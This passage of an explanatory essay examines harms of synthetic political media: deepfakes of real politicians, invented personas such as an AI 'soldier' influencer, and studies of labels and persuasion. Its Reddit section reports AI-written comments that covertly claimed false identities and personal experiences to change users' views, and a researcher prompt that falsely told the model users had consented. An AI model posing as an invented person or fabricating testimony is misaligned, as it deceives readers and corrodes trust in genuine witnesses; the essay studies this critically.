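Companies also attach provenance marks, which indicate where a file came from. OpenAI uses two kinds in its images. C2PA metadata, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is signed information stored with the file, such as which tool made it and when. SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, is an invisible pattern in the image itself.

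OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company combined metadata with watermarks in May. Metadata can hold more detail, but a watermark is more likely to survive when a file is uploaded or converted to another format. Since July OpenAI has also put the SynthID watermark in supported audio, and in October it announced an extension to text in the European Union.

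Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's verification page, which reports whether the file contains the company's signals. A positive result shows that the file came from OpenAI's tools, but OpenAI warns in its help pages that this doesn't confirm that the content is accurate or in the correct context, or identify who made it or why. If the page finds no signals, that proves little, because the image may come from another company's generator or may have lost its signals.

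The marks therefore can't distinguish the mayor from Rosa. If the campaign generates a portrait of each, both files can carry the same two marks. A real tenant's photograph can carry them too if the campaign uses ChatGPT to tidy the background, even though she agreed to appear and said everything on the page.

Camera manufacturers are adopting C2PA to certify photographs. But if the campaign hires an actor to pose as Rosa, the picture could have a valid record from the camera even though the testimonial beside it is false.

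Users can also ask OpenAI's image tools for a visible watermark. This would show voters that the portrait is synthetic, but some might still reasonably suppose Rosa is a real tenant who didn't want her face on a leaflet.

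## What harm comes from putting a real person in persuasive content?

Suppose the campaign's designer gets past every filter and turns item A into a video in which the mayor looks into the camera and says the invented sentence about nurses. The video can do four kinds of harm, and any of them can occur without the others.

A single video may give viewers several false beliefs about what the mayor said or did. *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025) discusses an imaginary deepfake of a woman called Ethel laughing at racist jokes. The video falsely suggests, among other things, that she laughed, met the man beside her, was recorded and agreed to the recording. Viewers of the mayor's video would likewise assume that she sat down with the campaign's film crew, which suggests an endorsement even if the sentence about nurses is vague.

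The video may also damage her reputation, or it may make many voters like her more. Either way, she has lost control over her own likeness, and a large "AI-generated" label wouldn't give it back. Viewers who find out about the fake also have a reason to doubt the next genuine recording, which harms everyone who relies on recordings.

The printed version of item A can cause the false belief and damage her reputation. It affects her control over her likeness much less, because it uses neither her face nor her voice. It hardly affects trust in recordings, because people don't treat a leaflet as a recording.

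### The Talarico advertisement

A 2026 advertisement shows how hard the harms can be to separate. On 11 March the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans, released an online video attacking James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026), an AI-generated Talarico narrates for nearly a minute and a half. By the NRSC's description, he reads old social media posts that boast about pronouns on his office's business cards, call white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat and claim that God is non-binary. In a PolitiFact fact-check, *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, Tuquero (2026) reports that the posts are real but the clips of him reading them are not.

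The synthetic Talarico also comments on the posts, saying "Oh, this one is so touching", according to the website The Slop. The Slop describes the label as faint, small text in a bottom corner, and the advocacy group Public Citizen called it "all but invisible" in *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*.

A person familiar with the NRSC's thinking defended the video in a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, saying that the words were Talarico's and that "all we have done is visualize them for voters using a modern tool". The person had no comment on the remarks that the advertisement appears to have invented.

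The defence has some force for the posts, because viewers are right to conclude that Talarico wrote them, and voters are entitled to judge a candidate by what he has written. It doesn't work for the asides, which he neither wrote nor said. They give viewers the impression that he still admires the posts and enjoys reading them aloud, when he might regret some of them.

The NRSC could have put the posts on the screen and hired a narrator, so it needs to justify whatever the synthetic performance adds to that version. The Bulwark's opinion piece *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* argues that the performance was meant to make a man who comes across as a normal teacher seem subtly "off". That is plausible, but nobody can say how much of any damage to his reputation came from his own words until someone shows the two versions to different groups and compares their opinions of him.

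James Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, later attacked him without claiming to quote him. In September, according to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake*, Paxton's campaign released a video of a fake Talarico rewriting the Bible, which can't be defended as his "real words".

### Losing control when nobody is fooled

The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter's account of deepfakes suggests that Talarico would still have a complaint if the NRSC had cut the asides and enlarged the label. *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not wrong in themselves. Whether a particular one is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. The most distinctive wrong, in her view, is using data that represent someone's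 face or voice to portray them in a way they would not accept.

De Ruiter starts from Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. Someone who makes a lifelike figure of another person act against that person's will uses them in this way. But there are many ways to disregard a person's will, so this doesn't explain why faces and voices matter so much. De Ruiter therefore adds an idea from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people don't have bodies so much as they are bodies. Others know us through our faces and voices, and we partly know ourselves that way. She cites women who found their faces in fake pornography, one of whom described a desperate wish to say "That's not me!"

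She derives from this a right to digital self-representation. It only forbids others to manipulate data representing a person's face or voice into hyper-realistic footage to which that person would object. It doesn't give people full control over how others represent them online. A label may prevent deception, but it doesn't remove the objection. Talarico's campaign objected, so on this account even the cleaned-up advertisement wrongs him.

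In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) objects that this account is incomplete. If the wrong lies in tampering with a person's social identity, it is unclear what is wrong with a deepfake that only its maker sees, or with one whose content is accurate. Kirkpatrick gives an example of an accurate deepfake in which someone recreates a pornographic actor's published scene frame by frame, using a body double and a synthetic version of the actor's face. Viewers learn nothing false about what the actor has done, yet Kirkpatrick thinks the actor has been wronged.

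Kirkpatrick compares a deepfake of a real person to a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and means to pay. Before A does, B steals A's chequebook, writes a cheque for exactly £50 and forges the signature. The amount is correct, but B has still wronged A, because only A had the authority to sign. Kirkpatrick argues that someone who makes a deepfake likewise usurps the person's authority over what is done in their name, and that admitting to the forgery doesn't make it permissible. The NRSC's defence resembles B pointing out that the amount was correct.

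De Ruiter's test offers a partial reply, since it depends on whether the person objects, and the actor presumably would. But a person can also object to a biography that is accurate but unflattering. Kirkpatrick's comparison helps explain why the actor's objection should count when nothing shown is false.

Kirkpatrick's own position has a weakness, however, because he seems to give the method of production more moral weight than the person shown would. To avoid banning portraits and cartoons, he distinguishes depiction, in which an artist interprets someone, from simulation, in which software uses a person's biometric data as raw material. He therefore accepts a realistic oil painting based on a celebrity's photograph but not a synthetic video. Yet if an impressionist and a make-up artist produced the same video of Talarico without software, Talarico would probably mind just as much.

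The distinction gives a clear answer to item D. The campaign used the tenant leader's face as raw material if it uploaded her photograph to make its poster, but not if the resemblance arose by chance. Kirkpatrick says explicitly that people have no right against mere resemblance. The tenant leader may still suffer because people falsely believe she backs the measure.

Neither philosopher objects to every synthetic performance of someone's written words. De Ruiter mentions a 2018 recording in which a company synthesised John F. Kennedy's voice delivering the speech he was due to give in Dallas on the day he died. Like the Talarico video, it joins real words to a performance that never happened. But Kennedy had intended to give that speech, whereas Talarico presumably never intended to read his old posts aloud for a Republican video.

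### What viewers believe

Experiments provide more evidence about false belief than about the other harms. In a study at Utah Valley University, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) compared real and AI-generated political videos. They asked 632 people how they would vote on a fictional federal housing assistance initiative, showed each person a randomly assigned video, and then asked about the vote again. The video was either real or AI-generated, and either for or against the initiative. The researchers told participants that the video might have been a deepfake only after they had answered the second time.

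Researchers found no statistically significant difference in opinion change between real and synthetic videos, and viewers rated the speakers about equally. Only 16.4% of those who saw a synthetic video identified it as one, while 58.7% thought it was real. People who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes were no better at classifying their video (40.5% correct) than those who weren't familiar at all (41.9%).

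The researchers conclude that deepfakes influence voters as effectively as real media, which goes a little beyond their data. A statistically insignificant difference doesn't prove that the effects are equal, and with roughly 158 people per video, the study could have missed a modest difference. They also measured the size of each person's change regardless of direction, so a viewer the video put off counted as much as one it persuaded. Because everyone saw a video, the comparison can't show how much either kind persuaded people. The finding that people rarely spotted the synthetic videos is better supported.

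It also fits the university's previous study (Utah Valley University, 2024), which divided 244 people into four groups of 61 and played them real or deepfake audio or video. According to the university's summary, the deepfakes scored as well as or better than the authentic material on credibility, trustworthiness and persuasiveness. More than half of the participants who rated deepfake content thought it was probably or definitely real.

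WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an older study that, unlike the previous two, tested a scandal about a well-known politician. It consisted of two survey experiments in autumn 2020 with 5,724 respondents. In the first, people scrolled through a newsfeed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, fake audio, text or a skit by an impersonator. The deepfake video deceived about 42% of its viewers, no more than the other formats did. People were more likely to doubt a scandal that reflected badly on their own party.

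Video generators have improved greatly since 2020, so video may now have an advantage over print. Still, the result is a reason not to treat printed quotations as harmless. If a rule blocks the synthetic video of the mayor but lets the campaign print the same invented sentence, much of the false belief could remain.

### Does the impression survive a label?

A fake may do damage even if nobody believes it. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) quotes a Reddit user who wanted a fabricated sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya. "Everyone will know it’s fake, but his reputation will be done," the user wrote. Apparently nobody made the video, so this is evidence only of what the user hoped would happen.

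Labels change how people judge deepfakes. In an experiment at Toronto Metropolitan University, participants watched deepfakes on a mock social media platform. Each video urged them to click a link and make a small payment, and one promoted a pseudoscientific health product. When a clear on-screen statement identified the video as a deepfake, participants rated the information and the source lower, and their trust fell significantly.

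This is encouraging for clear labels, but the NRSC's label was small and faint. The experiment also measured trust in the videos and their source, not lasting opinions of the person shown. A voter could completely distrust the Talarico video and still find him slightly ridiculous a month later. To detect that, researchers would need to ask about the candidate as well as the video, and ask again later.

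### Doubting the genuine recording

Rini's main worry is that deepfakes may lead people to stop believing real recordings, not that people will believe the fakes. Most of what we know about public life comes from testimony, or what other people tell us. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for testimony. Sometimes they correct it directly. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone, and he soon resigned. More often, knowing that they may have been recorded gives people a reason to tell the truth.

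Recordings deter lying only if people trust them more than the testimony they check. Rini argues that we treat a video almost as if we had seen the event ourselves, but trust a painting only as far as we trust the painter. If the public repeatedly sees politicians dismiss recordings as deepfakes, and sometimes turn out to be right, people will trust a video only as far as they trust whoever supplied it, and recordings will deter lying less.

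Rini considers the objection that public knowledge survived Photoshop, even though people have known for decades that photographs can be faked. She replies that video is more gripping than photographs, that machine learning lets fakers produce corroborating footage quickly and in bulk, and that until now people could settle doubts about a photograph by asking for video, but they have nothing comparable for settling doubts about video.

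Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, disputes the view of recordings on which this depends. He argues that we have trusted videos because of a social practice, in which newsrooms, for example, punish people who manipulate images, and not simply because a machine made them. Editors already violate the norms of this practice with selective cuts, altered speeds and false captions. On this view, deepfakes are another such violation, so they make video somewhat less reliable but don't turn it into a different kind of evidence. The remedy is to enforce the norms, partly through better detection software. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also disputes Rini's predictions, and doubts that the technology is especially suited to producing believable political misinformation.

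The "liar's dividend" is the benefit a politician gets from falsely dismissing a true story as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They proposed that the lie might work by making people unsure what is true or by rallying supporters against a hostile press or opposition. Both kinds of claim raised support for politicians facing a scandal, and raised it more than apologising or staying silent did. In an earlier version of the paper, Schiff and colleagues reported that the claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The claims did not reduce general trust in the media.

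These results favour Habgood-Coote over Rini, at least for the period they cover, because video still worked as a backstop. But the earlier version dates from 2023, before convincing synthetic video was cheap and familiar, and the finding about video is the one most likely to no longer hold. The Utah Valley study provides slight evidence of this, since 19.3% of all its participants guessed that they had seen a deepfake. If half of them saw a synthetic video, then about 22% of those who saw a genuine one must have called it fake. The researchers had just told participants that the video might be fake, but voters now often hear the same warning.

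Politicians can use the existence of fakes to dismiss genuine material. *The Liar's Dividend*, a commentary piece in The Present Age, describes Donald Trump dismissing an advertisement from Ontario as "probably AI". If a genuine, embarrassing clip of Talarico had appeared in October, he could have blamed the people who faked him in March, and a reasonable voter might have been unsure whether the clip was real.

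### Satire needs real targets

If all four harms counted equally in every case, nobody could mock a politician without permission, and that would be a serious loss. Satire of the powerful has to be about real people, because voters learn nothing about their actual governor from a sketch about an invented one. It also can't depend on consent, because the people who most deserve mockery could refuse.

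The two accounts of control only partly deal with this. Kirkpatrick explicitly permits a crude caricature of a politician, and de Ruiter's right covers only hyper-realistic footage, so cartoons are safe under both, but lifelike parodies are not. Gavin Newsom would presumably object to appearing at the controls of a robotic party machine, and the figure is not a caricature if software has copied his face. It seems more reasonable to accept that he loses some control, but that the public's interest in ridiculing a governor outweighs that loss, provided viewers can tell it is a joke.

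That condition is harder to meet than it looks. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party posted a fake video of Trump urging Belgium to leave environmental treaties. The party said it only meant to start a conversation, but Rini notes that some commenters seem to have thought the video was real.

A joke can also mislead people who recognise it as one. In June 2026 the conservative group Citizens for Sanity published a video of Talarico in a dress, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about "changing the gender of all your offspring". Most viewers will have realised that he never sang the song, but they may well have thought that he held the view. Tuquero points out that Talarico had said that month that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another of the group's videos showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border. He had called for a giant welcome mat, but also for "a lock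 on the door", which his critics often leave out. The group's AI advertisements received roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook.

So judging the harm requires asking both whether viewers think the scene happened and what those who get the joke will believe about the target afterwards. Exaggerating a position Talarico holds is ordinary satire, but attributing to him a position he rejects does much the same harm as a false quotation.

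### Public figures and private people

The case for satire is much weaker when the target is a private person. A local landlord with one building has little power for satirists to hold to account, and he can't easily answer back. By contrast, Talarico's spokesman replied to the NRSC's video through CNN and to the Citizens for Sanity videos through PolitiFact. If a leaflet quotes the landlord as saying that tenants should be grateful, nobody will fact-check it, and his neighbours may never hear that he didn't say it.

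For public figures, the larger concern is that readers will believe something false, because thousands of them may vote based on it. A false quotation attributed to a private person affects fewer decisions but can do that person more lasting damage. The sentence in Claude's prompt therefore makes sense as a way to protect voters, but among the people depicted, it covers those best able to defend themselves and leaves out private people such as the landlord.

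### Who can object for the dead?

OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. three weeks after launching its Sora app in 2025. According to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*, users had made lifelike videos of King stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and saying crude or racist things. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) links the pause to objections from King's daughter, Bernice A. King.

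Hardly anyone will have believed that King robbed a shop, so false belief explains little of what was wrong with these videos. They may have harmed his memory, and they may also have harmed living people by repeating racial stereotypes. The complaint about control is harder to apply to King, because he can't object and has no further use for his public identity.

De Ruiter proposes asking the next of kin, who are usually best placed to know what the person would have wanted, though she concedes that relatives sometimes disagree, particularly when money is involved. Some people settle the matter themselves, as the actor Robin Williams did by barring commercial use of his image and voice for 25 years after his death.

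OpenAI took a similar view, but its reasoning was awkward. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*, recognised "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but said that public figures and their families should have the final say over their likenesses. Taken literally, the second principle would let a dictator's children veto a film about his crimes. A family's wishes deserve more weight when someone wants to invent statements by a dead relative to sell a product or win a vote than when someone wants to examine what that relative did.

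If the rent-control campaign made a video of King endorsing its measure, voters would know that he couldn't have heard of the measure. But they might still falsely believe that he had said those words about an earlier housing dispute, even if his family had given permission for the video.

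## Can an invented person mislead an audience?

When item B presents Rosa as an actual tenant, no real person loses control of their face or reputation, and there is no real Rosa or family to object. The harm is mainly to readers, who may form false beliefs about what happened to a tenant, how many people back the measure, or who is speaking to them.

### What readers get wrong about Rosa

False testimony is a report of an experience nobody had. Rosa's account of her rent is false testimony even if $600 increases are common in the city, because no nurse lived through this one and described it. Real testimony is useful evidence because it depends on what happened. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that such increases are common, and that the campaign would be twice as likely to find a willing witness if they are. Hearing from a real witness should then raise the reader's estimate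 to about 67%. Hearing from Rosa should leave it at 50%, because the campaign could have written her page whether or not such increases were common.

A real tenant may not be much better evidence than an invented one about rents in general. Campaigns look for the most striking case, and in a large city they will probably find someone whose rent rose by $600 even if most rents were flat. But a real tenant at least shows that such an increase happened once, and a journalist can ask to see her lease.

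False consensus means that an audience believes in supporters who don't exist. (Psychologists also use the term for people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views.) It can happen without anyone describing an experience. If fifty invented tenants write "I'm voting yes" under a news article, readers learn nothing about rents, but the measure looks popular. Some voters will take that as a sign the measure is sensible, and others will feel safer supporting it in front of their neighbours. One Rosa adds little to the apparent support, so the harm depends heavily on how many supporters are invented.

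Borrowed standing is the credibility an invented person gets from who she seems to be. Rosa could leave out her rent and write only, "As a nurse, I know what this city asks of us." Readers trust nurses because of how real nurses behave, and the campaign would be using that trust without having persuaded any nurse to support the measure. Her ethnicity can similarly suggest that Latina tenants support it.

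Item C avoids these problems if readers notice the line saying that Rosa is an illustration. They may still find her story moving, but they have no reason to count her as a witness, a supporter or a nurse.

### The soldier who never served

Jessica Foster was an invented American soldier with an Instagram account. *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI*, a March 2026 Washington Post report published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how the account gained more than a million followers within four months of its first video at Thanksgiving 2025. More than 50 photos and videos showed her beside a fighter jet, in the desert in camouflage, and on a tarmac with Donald Trump. The account had no AI label. It linked first to OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, and then to Fanvue, a smaller competitor, where people could pay for more explicit material.

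Most of Foster's credibility came from her uniform, which suggested service and sacrifice, and from her pictures with presidents, which suggested that powerful people knew her. The pictures also falsely showed her attending events such as a "Border of Peace Conference", apparently a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. Some of her insignia were those of a staff sergeant and others were those of a one-star general.

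Many of the pictures showed real people, including Volodymyr Zelensky, Vladimir Putin and Lionel Messi, so an identity rule would have applied to part of the account. But whoever ran the account could have left those people out. A picture of Foster alone in the desert doesn't falsely depict any real person, and it still presents her as a soldier.

It is harder to establish how many people she fooled. The posts drew more than 100,000 comments. Some called her AI, while many others praised her looks or sent heart emojis. People can do the same for a character they know is invented, so those comments prove little. The user who asked "Why do you NEVER reply?" is better evidence that someone thought she was real. Her follower count shows that she attracted attention, but not that she changed anyone's opinion of Trump or the war with Iran.

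The effect on paying subscribers is easier to see. Fanvue labels such accounts as "generated or enhanced", but Foster's page placed her at the Fort Bragg army base and said she answered every message, adding "i am not a robot". Anyone who subscribed to talk to a soldier paid because of a false belief.

An invented person is also hard to disprove. When Republicans released their synthetic video of James Talarico, his spokesman could respond. Nobody could issue a denial on Foster's behalf, so the Post asked the Army, which found no record of her. Meta later confirmed that it had removed Foster's Instagram account, according to Politis' *AI-Generated 'MAGA Soldier' Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*. But in November, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined an X account for a soldier called "Anna Blackwell", which appears to reuse some of Foster's images. According to X's information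 page, the account is based in Nigeria and has changed its username seven times.

Foster was unusually successful, but she was one of many. Tuquero (2026) describes, in an April PolitiFact article, at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-generated soldiers, often crying or addressing their parents. Their videos had 29.6 million views in total. One soldier, standing in the snow, asked whether she had earned a follow and a thumbs up. The platforms removed the accounts after PolitiFact asked about them. However, Wilkins (2026) reported in October, in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, that content mills were still producing thousands of patriotic videos.

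These videos can hurt people who never buy anything or change a political opinion. The head of a support network for military families told Tuquero that the videos make families more anxious by showing scenes that may not reflect reality. A mother whose daughter is deployed may reasonably worry when she sees a young woman in uniform sobbing about the cold, and her worry depends on believing the woman is real.

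Companies have also used invented people to find customers. In *Dating App Cofounder Bails After Scandal Over Using Fake AI-Generated Influencers*, Landymore (2026) reported in August that a cofounder of Goose, a new gay dating app, had left after a scandal over the app's use of AI-generated influencers. Because a dating app sells access to other people, anyone who took the influencers for members would have been misled about the product.

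### What the Reddit experiment measured

Foster's account shows that an invented person can attract a crowd. An experiment by University of Zurich researchers came closer to measuring persuasion. They ran it on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their mind, at least in part.

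From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran accounts that posted AI-written replies without saying so. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions, which they assigned to posts at random:

- Generic replies, for which the models received only the post.
- Personalised replies, for which they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the poster's history.
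- Community-style replies, from a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The system produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked every reply for harmful content before an account posted it.

The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-style ones 9%. Human replies earned them about 3% of the time. The researchers add that no forum user ever said they suspected AI had written the replies.

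Those rates are impressive, but the comparison with people slightly favors the AI. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who quickly wrote two lines, whereas each AI reply was chosen over 15 others. The researchers also discarded posts that users later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. This could have skewed the rates if people who changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts.

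Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released. They used a language model to code the comments and checked a sample of its identity labels by hand. In 42.9% of the comments the writer claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past as a survivor or veteran, and in 64.7% the writer appealed to personal experience. A language model has no childhood, job or neighbours, so any comment that described such an experience as its writer's own was false testimony.

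Some comments included more than one invented person. One bot that said it worked in tech also claimed to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. According to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, some comments included entire invented families and several people's made-up life stories to add weight to an argument.

Together, the two findings don't show that invented identities made the replies persuasive. The researchers varied what the models knew about the poster, but not whether a reply claimed an identity. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't link the claims to deltas either. Even if they had found that replies claiming to be from survivors or veterans earned more deltas, the models might have chosen those identities for the topics where people are easiest to persuade. A proper test would be to post the same argument with and without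 a sentence such as "I'm a nurse", assigning the versions at random.

### Why critics condemned it

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025, after it had ended. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the identities the moderators found, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

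Much of the criticism concerned research ethics. The researchers didn't ask users for consent, had a model search their posting histories for personal traits, and broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. These complaints would stand even if no bot had claimed an identity. Not all of them apply to a rent-control campaign that posts as fifty invented tenants, because the campaign isn't running an experiment and wouldn't normally ask its readers for consent.

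The complaint about invented identities does apply here. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation because the bots falsely claimed things like "I am a black man." On this reading, posing as an invented person can count as impersonation. OpenAI could read its own ban on impersonation the same way.

Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to other people, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Her concern resembles Rini's that deepfakes weaken trust in genuine recordings. A real survivor who posts on the forum now faces readers who wonder whether she is a bot.

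The researchers defended the study by saying that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The first point has some merit for ordinary arguments. One comment in a discussion reproduced in their abstract is that paying physics teachers more than English teachers would breed resentment, which a reader can assess without knowing who wrote it. But "this is how it felt when it happened to me" is harder to assess that way, because its force comes from the speaker having been there, and people who ask for counterarguments haven't asked for invented evidence.

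The university at first defended the work, saying the project had yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. It also gave the lead researcher a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the ethics committee had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* says the researchers didn't follow it. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

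404 Media also quotes the prompt the team used to profile users. In it, the team told the model that the users "have provided informed consent", which was false, and that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy. A campaign could lie to an assistant about Rosa just as easily. The generic and personalised replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The released data don't record which model wrote which comment, so outsiders can't tell whether one model was more likely than the others to pose as a survivor.

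### An avatar from the viewer's own group

Researchers can study invented speakers without deceiving a public forum. For *Synthetic Diversity*, Wack and Parry (2025) recruited paid participants who knew they would watch political advertisements. The study is unusually close to the case of Rosa because it copies what a real movement did.

The movement wants the Western Cape, a province of South Africa, to become independent. The public associates the movement with the White minority, but it can't win without voters from other groups, so several organisations connected with it had used AI to create non-White supporters for their campaign material. Wack and Parry rebuilt one of the advertisements with a commercial avatar tool. A male avatar read the same script in front of the same blue background, and only his apparent ethnicity changed across versions.

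They recruited 1,025 residents of the province between May and July 2024 and analysed responses from 875. Of these, 441 were Black, 283 were people of colour (a separate official category in South Africa) and 151 were White. A control group of 130 saw no video. The rest saw a video with a White avatar, a Black avatar or an avatar representing people of colour. Half of the videos carried the words "Note: This video was created using AI tools."

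Participants then estimated how many of 100 residents of the province would vote in support of the independence movement, which measures perceived public support. They also rated how warmly they themselves felt about the movement on a scale from 0 to 100. Without a video, average warmth was 65 among White participants, 42 among people of colour and 31 among Black participants.

The results below are standardised coefficients (β), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Wack and Parry count any p-value below .05 as significant.

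| Comparison | Perceived public support | Personal warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Black avatar against White avatar | β = 0.07, p = .10 | β = 0.08, p = .07 |
| Avatar of the viewer's own ethnicity against other avatars, all viewers | β = 0.04, p = .268 | β = 0.03, p = .437 |
| The same comparison, Black viewers only | β = 0.12, p = .028 | β = 0.10, p = .065 |
| AI label, all viewers | β = 0.02, p = .685 | β = −0.04, p = .318 |
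| AI label, Black participants only | β = −0.01, p = .828 | β = −0.04, p = .382 |

Only one of the ten results is significant. Black participants who saw the Black avatar thought the movement had more public support than Black participants who saw another avatar did. If their answers varied about as much as everyone else's, a β of 0.12 means a difference of roughly seven points, such as a guess of 52 supporters per 100 residents instead of 45. That would be a substantial change for one short video. The invented man seems to have raised these viewers' estimates of public support, as false consensus predicts.

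The result is fragile, though. Wack and Parry had predicted an effect of shared ethnicity among participants generally, but found none in the full sample. They ran four tests of shared ethnicity, and a common correction for that would require a p-value below .0125, which .028 doesn't meet. The comparison also leaves out the people who saw no video, so it can't show whether the Black avatar raised perceived support or the other avatars lowered it. Seeing a White avatar promote secession might well have reminded Black viewers that they associated the movement with White people.

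The abstract overstates these results. It describes speakers of the viewer's own ethnicity as "more effective at mobilizing both personal and perceptions of societal support", even with AI labels. But the effect on personal support was not statistically significant among Black participants and was close to zero in the full sample. Some claims in the discussion section are weaker. It describes the evidence on labels as inconclusive, which seems right because a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

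Every speaker in the experiment was an avatar, so it did not compare an invented supporter with a real one. A real Black supporter reading the same script might have raised perceived support just as much, and viewers would have been responding to someone who existed. To measure what the deception adds, researchers would have to show another group a recording of such a supporter.

Participants also suspected that the videos were artificial, rating the likelihood that AI had made the one they saw at an average of 2.84 on a scale from 0 to 4. People who rated their own AI skills highly were more suspicious, although this was less true when the avatar shared their ethnicity. Since all the videos were AI-made, the study can't distinguish people who are good at spotting synthetic video from people who suspect everything.

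The avatar's ethnicity could affect viewers even if they suspected AI, because a video made with AI can still express a real person's views. A viewer might suppose that a Black supporter had used an avatar because he didn't want to be filmed, or that the movement wouldn't have chosen a Black avatar unless it had some Black supporters.

### What labels tell the audience

The note on the South African videos explained how they were made but didn't say that the man was invented. A campaign could add the same kind of note to item B, perhaps to satisfy a disclosure law, without correcting any false belief about Rosa.

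This may help explain why, in Tuquero's article, commenters didn't seem to realise that some of the soldier videos were fake even though they had AI labels. A simpler explanation is that the commenters never noticed the labels.

Experiments on labels have mostly tested labels that describe how the content was made. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article that looked like a BBC News page. It was about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. For half of the participants, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The researchers drew their sample at random from postal addresses, so their results are a better guide to the general public than those of most online experiments.

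The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that support depends on stable political beliefs that one article won't shift. Another possible explanation is that readers had no reason to change their minds, because whether a basic income would reduce poverty doesn't depend on who wrote the article. Rosa's testimony does depend on her existence, so a label that described her as invented could have a larger effect.

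The experiment also took place in mid-2024, when 53% of the participants asked about generative AI said they had heard little or nothing about it, or weren't sure. Reading a short explanation of the technology beforehand shrank the label's effect on perceived accuracy. Far more people use AI now, so the effect may be smaller today.

A more recent study suggests that labels can weaken a political message. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) describes research by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which put AI disclaimers on both real and fake videos. Voters distrusted the labelled videos more and were less receptive to their message. FiftyPlusOne gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much this conflicts with the British result. If the disclaimers had this effect on the real videos too, voters were reacting to the mention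 of AI rather than to anything false in them. The Toronto Metropolitan University experiment had a similar result, but its videos asked for money, which gave viewers more reason to be suspicious.

None of these experiments tested the line in item C. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by giving each of three groups Rosa's page with no label, with a note that AI made it, or with the statement that she isn't an actual tenant. They should then ask readers whether she exists, how many nurses support the measure, and how they would vote. A reader might correctly answer that Rosa is invented and still overestimate how many nurses agree with her.

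### The price of admitting to AI

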